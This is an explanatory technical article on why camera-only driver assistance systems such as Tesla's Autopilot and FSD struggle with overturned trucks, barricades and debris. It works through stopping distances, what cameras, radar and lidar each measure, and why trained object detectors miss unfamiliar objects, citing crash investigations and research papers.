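# Why camera-only driver assistance systems struggle with overturned trucks, barricades and other unusual road obstacles

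## Driver assistance, its sensors and the obstacles it rarely meets

A driver assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver supervises it and remains responsible for the driving. Most systems use cameras and radar to perceive the road, and some add lidar, a laser sensor. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. A camera-only system routinely handles lane lines and moving traffic, but it struggles with obstacles that rarely appear on roads, such as an overturned truck, a barricade across a lane or cargo that has fallen from a trailer.

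A crash in Taiwan on 1 June 2020 is the standard example. Early that morning, a delivery truck rolled over on National Highway 1 and came to rest across two lanes. It was daylight and traffic was light. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), most vehicles slowed and changed lanes. Nine minutes after the truck overturned, a Tesla drove straight into it. The driver told police he had set Autopilot, Tesla's older lane-keeping and cruise system, to 110 km/h and had expected the car to slow for any obstacle.

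This Tesla had a forward radar as well as cameras, as Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, pointed out in 4brad's *Tesla Autopilot slams into truck; this one is strange*. Since the car still did not stop, any explanation has to cover how the system used the sensor data and what the driver was supposed to do.

### Who is driving

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Driver assistance here means Level 2, in which the system continuously controls both steering and speed but the human is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and so is its newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets.

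SAE International, an engineering body, maintains the scale of automation levels. Under its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. This rule assigns responsibility clearly, but it is weaker as a safety measure because people are slow to resume a task they have mentally left. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that a drive can turn from uneventful to fatal within several seconds, while a supervisor who has tuned out can easily take tens of seconds to regain a grasp of the situation. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds.

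Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that brakes the car only when it predicts an imminent collision. SAE does not count it as driving automation because it intervenes briefly rather than performing part of the driving continuously. A simplified chart that SAE (2022) published for general readers lists it under Level 0. Emergency braking usually stays active whether or not driver assistance is on, and Templeton notes that a Tesla's is generally off only if somebody has disabled it. So when a Tesla on Autopilot hits a truck, both Autopilot and emergency braking have normally failed to prevent the crash. They are not independent safeguards, since both can depend on the same sensors and software.

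US law may eventually set a minimum standard for emergency braking. In May 2024, NHTSA issued performance requirements for light vehicles, with a deadline of 1 September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that by April 2026, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

A robotaxi carries passengers with no human responsible for the driving. This corresponds to Level 4, at which the system does all the driving within a limited service area. A Level 2 system can miss an overturned truck and still be working as its maker describes, because the maker relies on the driver to handle the cases the system can't. A robotaxi has no driver to handle those cases.

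### From sensor to brake

When a car stops for an obstacle, its sensors measure the scene, and detection software turns the measurements into objects or regions of occupied space. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the car brakes. In end-to-end driving, one trained network turns camera images into driving commands or a planned path. The network still has to do the same work, but the steps are harder to tell apart from outside.

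A camera records light in fine detail, and software has to infer distance from the image. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them. A lidar sends out laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections to map the shape of the surroundings as a cloud of points. Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensors into one estimate.

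A crash can begin at any link. Low sun, dust or fog can spoil the camera image before any software processes it. In March 2026 NHTSA reported on nine FSD incidents in poor visibility, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that the system fails to detect such conditions or to warn the driver properly. The image can also be faulty in good weather. Templeton mentions simulations of the Taiwan crash by the company Cognata, which suggested that the camera's exposure may have been too bright, leaving the white truck as a featureless blob. Only the car's video could confirm that.

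The software may fail to detect an obstacle that is clearly visible in the camera image, or may detect it and then lose track of it. In another group of poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Those failures probably began with the camera, which gave the software a poor image.

Other crashes begin when the system steers the car onto the wrong path. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, describes the institute's test drives of a Model S on public roads. The drives suggested that lane markings and road seams may confuse Autopilot where a highway splits. In September 2017 a Model S on Autopilot struck a divider between lanes in Hayward, California. If the markings misled the system there, it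 first steered towards the divider by mistake and then failed to brake for it.

The last step is the decision to brake, which the Taiwan crash illustrates. Templeton reasons that the radar will generally have received strong reflections from the truck, but that these showed only that something was stationary. The hedge in the central reservation was also stationary, and radar of that type cannot always separate an object in the left lane from one beside it. Because the road curved to the right, the hedge lay directly in line with the lane. A car that braked for every such reflection would also brake for hedges, and this false braking for an obstacle that is not there, which drivers call phantom braking, endangers the vehicles behind. Designers therefore require some confidence before the car brakes. The more they require, the more often the car will fail to detect a real obstacle or to act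 on it in time.

Templeton inferred his account from video and general knowledge of radar, and he called it baffling that so large an object did not trigger a response. Tesla declined to comment to him, even on whether Autopilot was engaged.

### Unknown objects, unknown positions, missed meanings

Detection software learns from examples, usually images in which people have marked the cars, trucks and pedestrians. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on. A scene can be out-of-distribution for a model even if a person would easily recognise it. For example, nearly all drivers would recognise an overturned truck, though few have ever come across one on the road.

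Road obstacles can be unusual in quite different ways, and the differences affect which sensor or software might help.

Debris such as a mattress, a ladder or spilled timber may not match any category the model was trained on. Adding categories helps only to a limited extent, because the next piece of debris will probably look different from the earlier ones. The software needs some way to detect that a solid object is in the lane without first identifying it.

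Driver assistance software may have been trained to recognize trucks from a vast number of examples, but nearly all of them show upright trucks, so an overturned one is unfamiliar. Templeton expects Tesla's software to identify the back of a truck and perhaps, by 2020, the side of an upright one. The Taiwan car was approaching the truck's roof, a flat pale rectangle with no wheels, lights or number plate where a model would have learned to find them.

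A driver assistance system may recognize a barricade without understanding that it closes the lane. Such barricades mostly stand in work zones, where construction has changed the lanes. Even if the software detects every cone and board correctly, the planner may choose a path between them because the gap is wide enough for a car. Lidar would measure each cone's position to within centimetres, but it would not solve this problem, since most of the closed lane is in fact empty. Lidar is more relevant to overturned trucks and debris, where the main difficulty is detecting that the space ahead is occupied, because it measures this directly.

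A single crash can involve both rare and familiar obstacles. The driver of the overturned truck in Taiwan was standing in the lane to warn traffic and had to jump clear of the Tesla. Pedestrians are rare on motorways but very common in training data, and Templeton thought a vision system from that time should almost never miss one. This gave him reason to wonder whether Autopilot had been on. If it was, the truck's unusual appearance explains only part of the failure.

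### How Tesla came to use cameras alone

Tesla's Autopilot hardware of October 2014 consisted of one forward camera, a forward radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. At first the radar mainly confirmed what the camera had detected. A software update in September 2016 gave the radar and camera equal roles in detecting obstacles. In October 2016 Tesla increased the number of cameras to eight and kept the radar and ultrasonic sensors.

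Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, starting with Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America delivered from May, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Tesla calls the camera-only system Tesla Vision. It argued that people drive by sight and that cars could do the same.

For cars built after 27 April 2021, NHTSA immediately withdrew the marks on its website that credited the two models with automatic emergency braking and three other safety functions. Consumer Reports and IIHS then moved to withdraw their top endorsements (Fortune, 2021). These decisions reflected a lack of verification and are little evidence of how well the new system braked. *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that IIHS was satisfied once it had tested the cars. Until May 2022, Tesla also limited the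 use of Autopilot's steering to speeds up to 75 mph in cars without radar (Electrek, 2022).

Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022. In October 2022 it stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, and planned to do the same for the Model S and Model X in 2023, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022). The ultrasonic sensors served mainly for parking and for detecting objects close to the car, so removing them has little effect on how well the car detects a truck 100 metres ahead, though removing the radar might affect this.

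Crider reports in *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision on Model 3 & Ys* that in August 2022 Tesla also began sending Tesla Vision as a software update to cars it had already sold with a radar. Tesla's *2021+ Model X Service Manual* lists the radar heater as non-functional since the introduction of Tesla Vision. NHTSA's investigation of FSD covers an estimated 2.4 million Teslas from model years 2016 to 2024. Many of these cars left the factory with a radar, but the agency describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras.

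Any Tesla that crashed on Autopilot before mid-2021 had a forward radar, so it was not "camera-only". This includes the Taiwan car and the Model S that drove into a crossing truck near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a fatal crash that the NTSB, the US accident investigator, examined in detail. For crashes after August 2022, the year of manufacture no longer establishes whether a car was using radar, because a car fitted with one may have been driving on cameras alone.

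### What other makers fit in 2026

Tesla's choice is unusual. The vast majority of cars with the more capable Level 2 systems combine cameras with radar, and Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Lidar’s Place as a Mass-market Automotive Sensor* calls Tesla "somewhat of an outlier".

Its closest follower is the Chinese maker Xpeng. According to EVMagz, Xpeng was among the first to put lidar in a mass-produced car, on the costlier versions of its P5 in September 2021. The company has since dropped lidar, and Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) describes its move to "pure vision" as complete. In China, the debate is between pure vision and lidar, so the phrase alone does not establish that a given Xpeng has no radar, and "camera-led" is the safer description.

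Much of the Chinese industry uses lidar. Li Auto and NIO are committed to it, according to Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?*. Xiaomi fits both lidar and an advanced radar to every version of its YU7, as Laserfair's *Lidar vs. Pure Vision* reports. Unlike Xpeng, Aito has switched the cheaper versions of its M7 from cameras alone to a combined lidar and camera unit behind the windscreen, according to TechInsights' *2025 Aito M7 Incabin Limera (LiDAR+Camera) Deep Dive Teardown* (2026). Price is part of the reason for using lidar. An analyst quoted in The Drive put some recent units at under $200.

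Only a minority of new cars have lidar, even in China. Carmakers there installed 3.21 million units in passenger cars in 2025, more than double the year before, and the installation rate reached 16.6% that November, according to the *LiDAR (Automotive, Pan-Robotics, etc.) Application Research Report, 2025-2026*. In cars priced below 100,000 yuan, lidar comes mostly on top versions or as an option, and some of the functions it should support are not yet available, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Chinese regulation does not require lidar either. The draft safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems sets how far a car must be able to perceive but does not prescribe a type of sensor, according to Gasgoo, which checked the text.

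Demand for lidar is slower elsewhere. Many carmakers are turning to imaging radar, which has finer resolution than conventional radar, or reserving lidar for the models they build in China, according to TechInsights' *Automotive Lidar Market Consolidates on China*. The American carmaker Rivian plans to offer lidar on its R2, but customers will not receive it until 2027. Castillo (2026), who owns two Rivians, argues in *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* that cameras have improved enough for the company to drop the plan. Waymo and Zoox robotaxis both carry lidar, according to InsideEVs.

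## What a camera, a radar and a lidar each measure

To stop for an overturned truck, a car's software must determine that something solid is in the lane while there is still room to brake. This section works through the example of a car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) towards a stationary trailer 2.5 m across, to show how much room the car needs and what each sensor can contribute.

Suppose a car travels 15 m in the half second between detection and braking. Its braking distance after that is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, which gives 67 m for hard braking at 7 m/s² and 156 m for gentle braking at 3 m/s². The car therefore needs about 82 m in total to stop hard and 171 m to stop gently. These values are illustrative assumptions, and a wet road would lengthen the hard-braking distance in particular.

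If the system confidently detects the trailer at 171 m, the car can slow smoothly, and the vehicles behind have time to react if the detection is wrong. At 82 m, the car must brake hard immediately or it will hit the trailer. It covers the 89 m between those points in 2.9 seconds, so the system has only that long to collect better evidence.

### Inferring distance from an image

Because a camera records only the direction and brightness of light, a large object far away and a small one nearby can produce the same image. The size of the image follows from similar triangles:

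image width = focal length × real width ÷ distance

If the focal length is in pixels, the result is too. A sensor with 1,280 pixels across a 50° field of view has a focal length of about 1,370 pixels. The trailer then spans 23 pixels at 150 m, and a 20 cm piece of debris spans about 3 pixels at 80 m.

These assumptions are close to the older Tesla hardware. Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* lists a resolution of 1280 × 960 for Hardware 3, and the enthusiast site TeslaTap gives the main forward camera a 50° field of view. The newer AI4 cameras produce images 2,896 pixels wide. With the same field of view, the trailer would span 52 pixels and the debris 8. Part of that gain only makes up for the loss of the separate narrow-angle camera, which AI4 cars no longer have.

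Twenty-three pixels are enough to show that something is there, but they are a poor basis for judging its distance. If the software recognises the object and assumes a real width, it can rearrange the formula to solve for distance. But if it mistakes the 2.5 m trailer for a car 1.8 m wide, it will place the trailer at 108 m instead of 150 m. *Disparity Sliding Window* (2018) points out that a 20 m error in the depth of an object well beyond 100 m hardly changes its width in pixels. For example, moving the trailer from 150 m to 170 m narrows its image from 23 pixels to 20.

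Software can also estimate distance from the point where the object meets the road, which appears closer to the horizon in the image the farther away the object is. For a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, that point is only 13 pixels below the horizon at 150 m. If the car's nose tips up or down by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate could be as low as 126 m or as high as 185 m.

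Huang (2026), in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, puts typical single-camera depth errors at 15–30%, and higher beyond 50 m. At 150 m, even a 15–30% error is 23–45 m. Huang adds that single-camera methods must recognise an object before they can estimate its distance, so they cannot do this for fallen cargo they don't recognise. This is true of the width method above. Neural networks that estimate depth for every pixel do not need to recognise the object, but they still depend on their training examples.

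A camera can still be useful for controlling speed despite errors of this kind. Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, worked out how imaging geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing-speed estimates, and drove their adaptive cruise control for thousands of miles on highways. But such a system mostly follows moving cars, which have predictable sizes and low closing speeds.

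Two cameras side by side can measure distance without recognising anything. The same point appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, equals the focal length times the spacing of the cameras, divided by distance. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives the error from this:

depth error = distance² ÷ (focal length × camera spacing) × disparity error

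Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. The Intel paper puts the disparity error at about 0.1 pixel. Alignment appears to matter more than the choice of algorithm. *See far with TPNET* (2018) cites a comparison in which methods for measuring fractions of a pixel differed by less than 1/30 of a pixel, while calibration deviations caused an average error of 1/10 of a pixel.

Huang's example is a truck with cameras 30 cm apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An object at 200 m produces a disparity of 3 pixels, so an error of 0.1 pixel shifts the distance estimate by about 7 m. An error of a whole pixel would put the object at 150 m or 300 m. With the cameras 12 cm apart, the same 0.1-pixel error shifts the estimate by 17 m.

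Tesla's forward cameras were not designed as a matched stereo pair. Electrek's *Here’s what Tesla’s Autopilot 2.0 can see with its 8 cameras* describes a narrow, a main and a wide camera with nominal ranges of 250, 150 and 60 m. Their views overlap, but the cameras sit close together behind the windscreen, so any disparity between their images is very small at long range.

### Why motion helps least straight ahead

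A moving car can also estimate distance by comparing images that one camera takes from successive positions. At 110 km/h, the camera moves 15 m in half a second, much farther than the spacing between any two cameras on a car could be. The method works well for objects beside the road but badly for objects in the lane.

As the car moves forward, each stationary point slides outward from the centre of the image. Its speed across the image equals its distance from the centre, in pixels, times the car's speed, divided by the distance to the point. A point directly ahead therefore does not move. A post 150 m ahead and 5 m to the side moves at 9.3 pixels per second, while the edge of the trailer, 1.25 m from the centre line, moves at 2.3 pixels per second.

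The remaining cue is looming, the growth of an object's image as the car approaches. At 150 m, the trailer's image widens by 4.7 pixels per second, or about 0.16 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second. Dividing the image's width of 23 pixels by this rate of 4.7 pixels per second gives a time to collision of 4.9 seconds. The calculation does not require the object's size or identity, so it is attractive for unfamiliar obstacles.

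Such slow growth is hard to measure. Over the next half second, the image widens from 22.9 to 25.5 pixels, and the true time to collision falls to 4.4 seconds. A one-pixel error in the measured growth would change the estimate to either 3.2 or 7.2 seconds. Software can reduce the error by combining many edges and frames, but that takes time. At 82 m the image grows more than three times as fast as at 150 m, but by then the car already has to brake hard.

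### Darkness, glare and fog

A camera depends on differences in brightness to distinguish an object from its background. A pale trailer roof against a bright sky may produce almost no edge in the image, and extra pixels don't help if the two are equally bright. At night, an overturned truck may have no lamps or reflectors facing traffic, and dipped headlights cast little light on an object 150 m away.

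Some of the light from a low sun or oncoming headlights scatters in the windscreen and lens and spreads over the image, which reduces contrast. Where the light is strong enough, it saturates pixels, driving them to their maximum value and erasing the detail there. Electrek lists a dynamic range of about 110 decibels for the Hardware 3 sensor and more than 120 for the AI4 sensor, equivalent to brightness ratios of roughly 300,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1. The wider range makes saturation less likely, but it does not remove light that a dirty windscreen has scattered.

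Tesla's manual, *About Autopilot*, lists heavy rain, poorly lit roads at night and bright light among the conditions in which Autopilot features may not work as intended. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2026) distinguishes conditions that a car can overcome from those it can't. Wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some light sources. The agency is concerned about the rest, such as fog, airborne dust and glare that prevent the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. It asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those distances are the ones to compare with 82 m and 171 m.

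Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance. Visibility is the distance at which a dark object's contrast falls to 5%, so in fog with a visibility of 200 m, about 11% of the contrast remains at 150 m. A person or a camera might just make out the trailer at that distance, but the software would have far weaker edges to work with.

### What a radar measures well and badly

A radar measures distance from the time a radio echo takes to return, which is one microsecond for an object 150 m away. It also measures closing speed from the Doppler effect, the rise in an echo's frequency when the object is getting closer. The shift is twice the closing speed divided by the wavelength. Fortune (2016) reported that Elon Musk gave the wavelength of Tesla's radar as 3.9 mm, so the trailer's echo returns about 15.7 kHz higher. A radar can measure closing speed directly at long range, while a camera has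 to infer it from a few pixels of growth in the object's image.

Continental Engineering Services lists a range of 250 m for the ARS 430, a conventional long-range radar. It also says the radar's near-range scan can separate objects that differ by 0.39 m in distance or 0.43 km/h in speed.

Radar is weakest at measuring direction. *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025) explains that a radar has no lens or narrow laser beam to separate directions. Instead, it compares signals across an array of antennas, and a wider array separates directions more finely. *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation* (2022) gives the smallest separable angle, in radians, as the wavelength divided by the width of the array. For an array 8 cm wide, that is about 2.8°, or 7 m sideways at 150 m.

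The ARS 430 has a finer published resolution of 1.6°, but at 150 m this is still 4.2 m, wider than a motorway lane. According to the 2022 paper, the best arrays, about 10 cm wide, achieve 1°, or 2.6 m at that distance.

A radar can locate a single object accurately and still lack the resolution to separate it from another nearby. The ARS 430 can locate a single reflector to within 0.1°, or 26 cm at 150 m. It could place the trailer precisely on an empty airfield, but on a motorway the trailer may stand beside a guard rail that reflects from the same distance, and the two echoes can merge.

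### Why conventional systems discount stationary objects

Radar can normally use closing speed to separate echoes that arrive from nearly the same direction. If a car is travelling at 110 km/h, it closes on a truck moving ahead of it at 90 km/h at only 20 km/h, but on the guard rail beside the truck at 110 km/h. Closing speed can't separate a stopped truck from the guard rail, bridges or signs, because the car closes on all of them at the same speed.

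The measured speed of a stationary object varies with the cosine of its angle from the direction of travel (*RadarTrack*, 2025). But for a post 5 m to the side at 150 m, the difference from an object dead ahead is only 0.06 km/h, a seventh of the smallest difference the ARS 430 radar can resolve.

Height is even harder to judge. One 77 GHz car radar, according to technical data filed with the FCC, the US communications regulator, has a vertical field of view of 14°, which covers almost 37 m at a distance of 150 m. On a flat road, a bridge 5 m above the radar stays in view until the car is about 41 m away. To stop for a real obstacle at the same distance as the bridge, the car would have to start braking hard at 82 m, so it cannot wait to see whether the object leaves the radar's view.

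Tesla described the same problem in its post announcing the September 2016 software update, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*. The post explains that a bridge over a dip in the road often appears to be on a collision course, and that by the time the road's pitch changes it is too late to brake. Echo strength is also an unreliable guide to an object's size. According to the post, metal reflects radar like a mirror, while wood and painted plastic are almost transparent to it. The concave bottom of a drinks can may look like a large obstacle, and a stack of timber could presumably return a much weaker echo than its size suggests.

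Designers respond by discounting stationary objects. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* that radar detects these objects well, despite a common belief that it cannot. They say systems often ignore the detections to avoid false braking at overhead structures, especially when the object has not moved while in view. Ford's cruise control has such a rule above 65 mph (105 km/h), according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), so the rule would apply at the speed in this example.

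These false alarms do happen in practice. Scholtes and Eckstein cite driving data from the company comma.ai with ten emergency-braking events in which the human driver did not intervene. Overhead structures triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more. Ten events are too few to estimate how often false alarms occur. They also note that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, required three metres of clear space on each side of the car in its emergency-braking tests. This removes much of the roadside clutter that makes stationary obstacles difficult for radar.

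Tesla's proposed remedy in 2016 was a whitelist of harmless stationary objects. If several cars drove safely past a stationary radar object, Tesla would add its location to the list. Cars would brake mildly at first for objects not on the list, and at full strength only when about 99.99% certain of a collision. This approach suits bridges, which stay where they are, and a newly overturned truck would not be on the list. A truck lying directly beneath a whitelisted bridge would be harder to handle, because its location would already be on the list.

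Radar's clearest advantage over a camera is in poor visibility. Scholtes and Eckstein report that fog and dust have little or no effect on radar, although intense rain shortens its range.

### What imaging radar changes

An imaging radar, which makers often call 4D radar, has a larger array that also measures elevation. At 150 m, a bridge 5 m higher than the trailer is 1.9° above it. If the radar can separate those two directions, the system can use that difference to brake for the trailer and ignore the bridge. Continental's *Fifth Radar Generation Meets Future Requirements for Automated Driving* gives the example of detecting the tail of a traffic jam under a bridge.

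Several such radars are on sale. Aumovio, formerly Continental's automotive business, lists a range of 300 m and "real height measurement" for its *ARS540*. Aumovio's (2025) data sheet for a related sensor gives a distance resolution of 0.22 m. Bosch's *Front radar premium* offers improved classification of obstacles such as tyres and pallets. These product descriptions do not include how often the sensors miss an obstacle or cause false braking.

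The radar still returns far fewer points than a lidar. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, describe the points as sparse and uneven, with errors from echoes that take indirect paths. Standard processing also discards echoes below a threshold before a detection network receives the data, which could remove small debris. Some networks add points to fill the gaps. R2LDM, which Wu and colleagues review, was trained on paired radar and lidar data and produces six to ten times as many points. These extra points are predictions, and they may be wrong for an unusual object if the network was trained on ordinary traffic.

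Another approach combines radar echoes from successive positions of the car, as if they came from one much longer antenna. The 2022 paper on this technique presents it as a way to locate parked vehicles, poles and kerbs. Like motion parallax, it works poorly for an obstacle in the lane ahead, because only movement across the line of sight lengthens the effective antenna, and a car driving straight at a trailer makes almost no such movement.

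### Counting lidar points

Each laser pulse that hits the trailer gives a distance. According to Huang, these distances are accurate to the centimetre level, with or without daylight. Together, the measured points show a surface rising from the road, whether or not the software recognises it as a trailer.

How clearly the trailer stands out in a lidar scan depends on the angle between pulses. At an assumed 0.1°, neighbouring pulses are 26 cm apart at 150 m. If the trailer's visible face is 2.5 m wide and 2.5 m tall, about 90 pulses hit it in each scan. With the rows 0.2° apart instead, about 45 would. At 0.1°, the bridge that a conventional radar confuses with the trailer would appear 19 rows higher than the trailer.

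Huang is less optimistic about long range and estimates that a lidar with 128 rows puts only a few points on a vehicle at 200 m. A lidar with points spaced 0.1° apart horizontally and vertically would put about 20 on the back of a car at that distance, so the number depends heavily on the product. Huang's comparison also gives lidar a range of under 200 m. That can cover both stopping distances, but leaves less than 29 m beyond the 171 m needed for gentle braking.

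Small debris is difficult for lidar to detect too. At 80 m the pulses are 14 cm apart, and a 20 cm box receives about two points per scan. Software that removes stray returns from dust or rain may also remove these points. A plank 5 cm thick, lying flat across the lane, would fall between rows of pulses in about two scans out of three. Detection becomes more likely as the car approaches, but at 80 m the car is already too close to stop in time, even with hard braking.

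A lidar has a shorter range for dark surfaces because they return less light. For an object that fills the laser beam, the returning light is proportional to reflectivity and falls with the square of distance. Under this simple model, a lidar that can just detect a pale panel at 250 m would detect a surface one tenth as reflective only from about 79 m. A strip of black tyre is therefore harder to detect than a white trailer.

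Fog affects lidar more than a camera because the laser light has to cross it twice. If the fog in the earlier example weakens infrared and visible light equally, about 11% of the light would survive the 150 m to the trailer and about 1% would survive the round trip. Huang quotes a comparison in which the share of valid lidar data fell to 40% in heavy rain and 20% in fog, against 70% for stereo cameras in both. Huang is arguing for stereo cameras, and the percentages can't be converted into a detection distance without the density of the fog, but they are consistent with fog affecting lidar more. A carmaker concerned mainly with fog therefore has more reason to add radar than lidar.

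The table compares the three sensors using the same example. The pixel and point counts assume clear conditions.

| | Camera | Conventional radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures directly | Direction and brightness | Distance, closing speed and rough direction | Distance and direction |
| Trailer at 150 m | 23 pixels wide, or 52 with AI4 resolution | An echo blurred over roughly 4–7 m | About 90 points |
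| 20 cm object at 80 m | 3 pixels wide, or 8 with AI4 resolution | Depends on material and shape | About 2 points |
| Main difficulty with a stationary obstacle | Inferring its distance | Separating it from bridges, signs and guard rails | Too few points if it is small, dark or distant |
| Darkness | Relies on headlights, lamps and reflectors | No effect | Little effect |
| Glare | Loses contrast or saturates | No effect | Little effect |
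| Fog | Loses contrast | Little or no effect | Loses range |

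## Why trained recognition fails on unfamiliar objects

Even when a camera captures a sharp image of an overturned trailer, the software still has to recognize it, and how well it does so depends on its training.

### Training a detector on a fixed list

An object detector learns from images in which people have boxed every car, truck and pedestrian and labeled each box with a class from a fixed list. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines 3D object detection as finding and locating all objects "from a predefined set of classes".

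During training, the network proposes many candidate boxes in each image and scores each one for every class. The training program compares these candidates with the boxes people drew, measuring overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A candidate that overlaps enough, often by at least half, takes the class of the box it matches, and every other candidate counts as background. The program then adjusts the network to make the correct labels more probable, and repeats this many times over the whole collection.

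On the road, the network scores new candidates in the same way. The software discards those below a confidence threshold, removes duplicates and passes the rest to the planner.

Objects missing from the training data may be "misclassified or entirely ignored", according to Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. The background label helps explain why a detector ignores them. If a mattress lay beside the road in a training image, nobody drew a box around it, so training penalised the network for responding to it and may have taught it to ignore mattresses. A detector is more likely to misclassify an object that shares features with a listed class. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, give the example of a detector that mistakes a heavy metal object for trash, so the car drives on.

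An overturned truck is a different problem, because trucks are on the list of known classes. Li and colleagues distinguish unseen classes from known objects with unfamiliar features, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar. An overturned truck is in the second group. Trucks also overturn on ordinary motorways, where driver assistance is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes gaps of this kind, where a situation falls inside a system's intended operating conditions but the training data barely covers it.

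Examples of unusual objects are scarce even in large datasets. *M4World* (2026) describes a model that generates artificial driving video. The model was trained on about 40,000 ten-second clips, and many of the rare objects appeared in fewer than five of them. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents a dataset of real motorway accidents with ten crash sequences, one of which shows a vehicle overturning. Roadside cameras recorded the sequences, so the viewpoint also differs from a car's.

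Rare examples have little influence on training. The usual penalty for a candidate is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct label. If that probability is 1%, the penalty is 4.6. If only one truck in 100,000 is overturned, a penalty of 4.6 on every overturned truck adds less than 0.00005 to the average penalty for trucks. Developers can counteract this by showing the network rare examples more often. *M4World* describes fine-tuning its model for each rare object on a mixture in which half the clips contained that object.

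The box format also assumes that vehicles are upright. *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that most driving work records an object's orientation only as its heading, the direction it faces on the ground. *Cityscapes 3D* (2020) added labels for pitch and roll, the angles by which a vehicle tips forwards or sideways. Without a roll angle, a detector can't describe a truck as lying on its side, but it could still draw an upright box around the space the truck fills, which would be enough for braking.

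### How weak evidence produces high confidence

A network's raw scores can be any numbers. Many classifiers convert them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of class *i* = exp(score of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a detector chooses among truck, car, pedestrian and background. For an upright truck, it might produce scores of 6, 2, 0 and 1, which give a 97.3% probability of truck. For the pale roof of an overturned truck, the scores might be 1, 0, −1 and 5, which give a 97.3% probability of background and only 1.8% of truck. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the software reports no object in the lane.

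Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so if every score for the roof were 10 lower, the result would still be 97.3% background, even though the evidence for every option would be weaker. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and there is no label for a solid object outside the trained classes. The nearest label is background, which the network also assigns to empty road.

Many detectors calculate a separate probability for each class, and for an unfamiliar object all of these can be low. If none exceeds the threshold, the software discards the candidate, and the obstacle is missing from the detector's output. Developers can add an anomaly score, which estimates how unlike the training data an input is, but they then have to decide how the car should respond to a high score.

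### Rotating a school bus

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues measured how much recognition depends on a familiar pose. They used detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including 20 vehicles such as a school bus and a fire truck. All 30 belonged to classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first rendered each object from 36 ordinary angles. Google's Inception-v3 classifier identified 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so using artificial images did not by itself lower its accuracy.

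The researchers then rotated and moved the objects at random. For the median object, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time, and it did poorly in bright, medium and dim light. The 3.09% figure overstates the problem on a road, because the random images included tiny, distant objects and vehicles standing on end.

In a second test, closer to the case of an overturned truck, Alcorn and colleagues started with poses that had been classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time. Changing only the roll angle caused an error in 81% of cases, changing the pitch in 83%, and turning the object about its vertical axis in 69%. The smallest change in roll that caused an error was typically about 9°, whereas a truck on its side has rolled by 90°.

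The classifier's wrong answers usually had lower confidence than its right ones, with medians of 0.21 and 0.41. A confidence threshold would therefore remove many of the wrong labels, but in a car it would also discard the detection of the truck. Across the 30 objects, the classifier still assigned 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.

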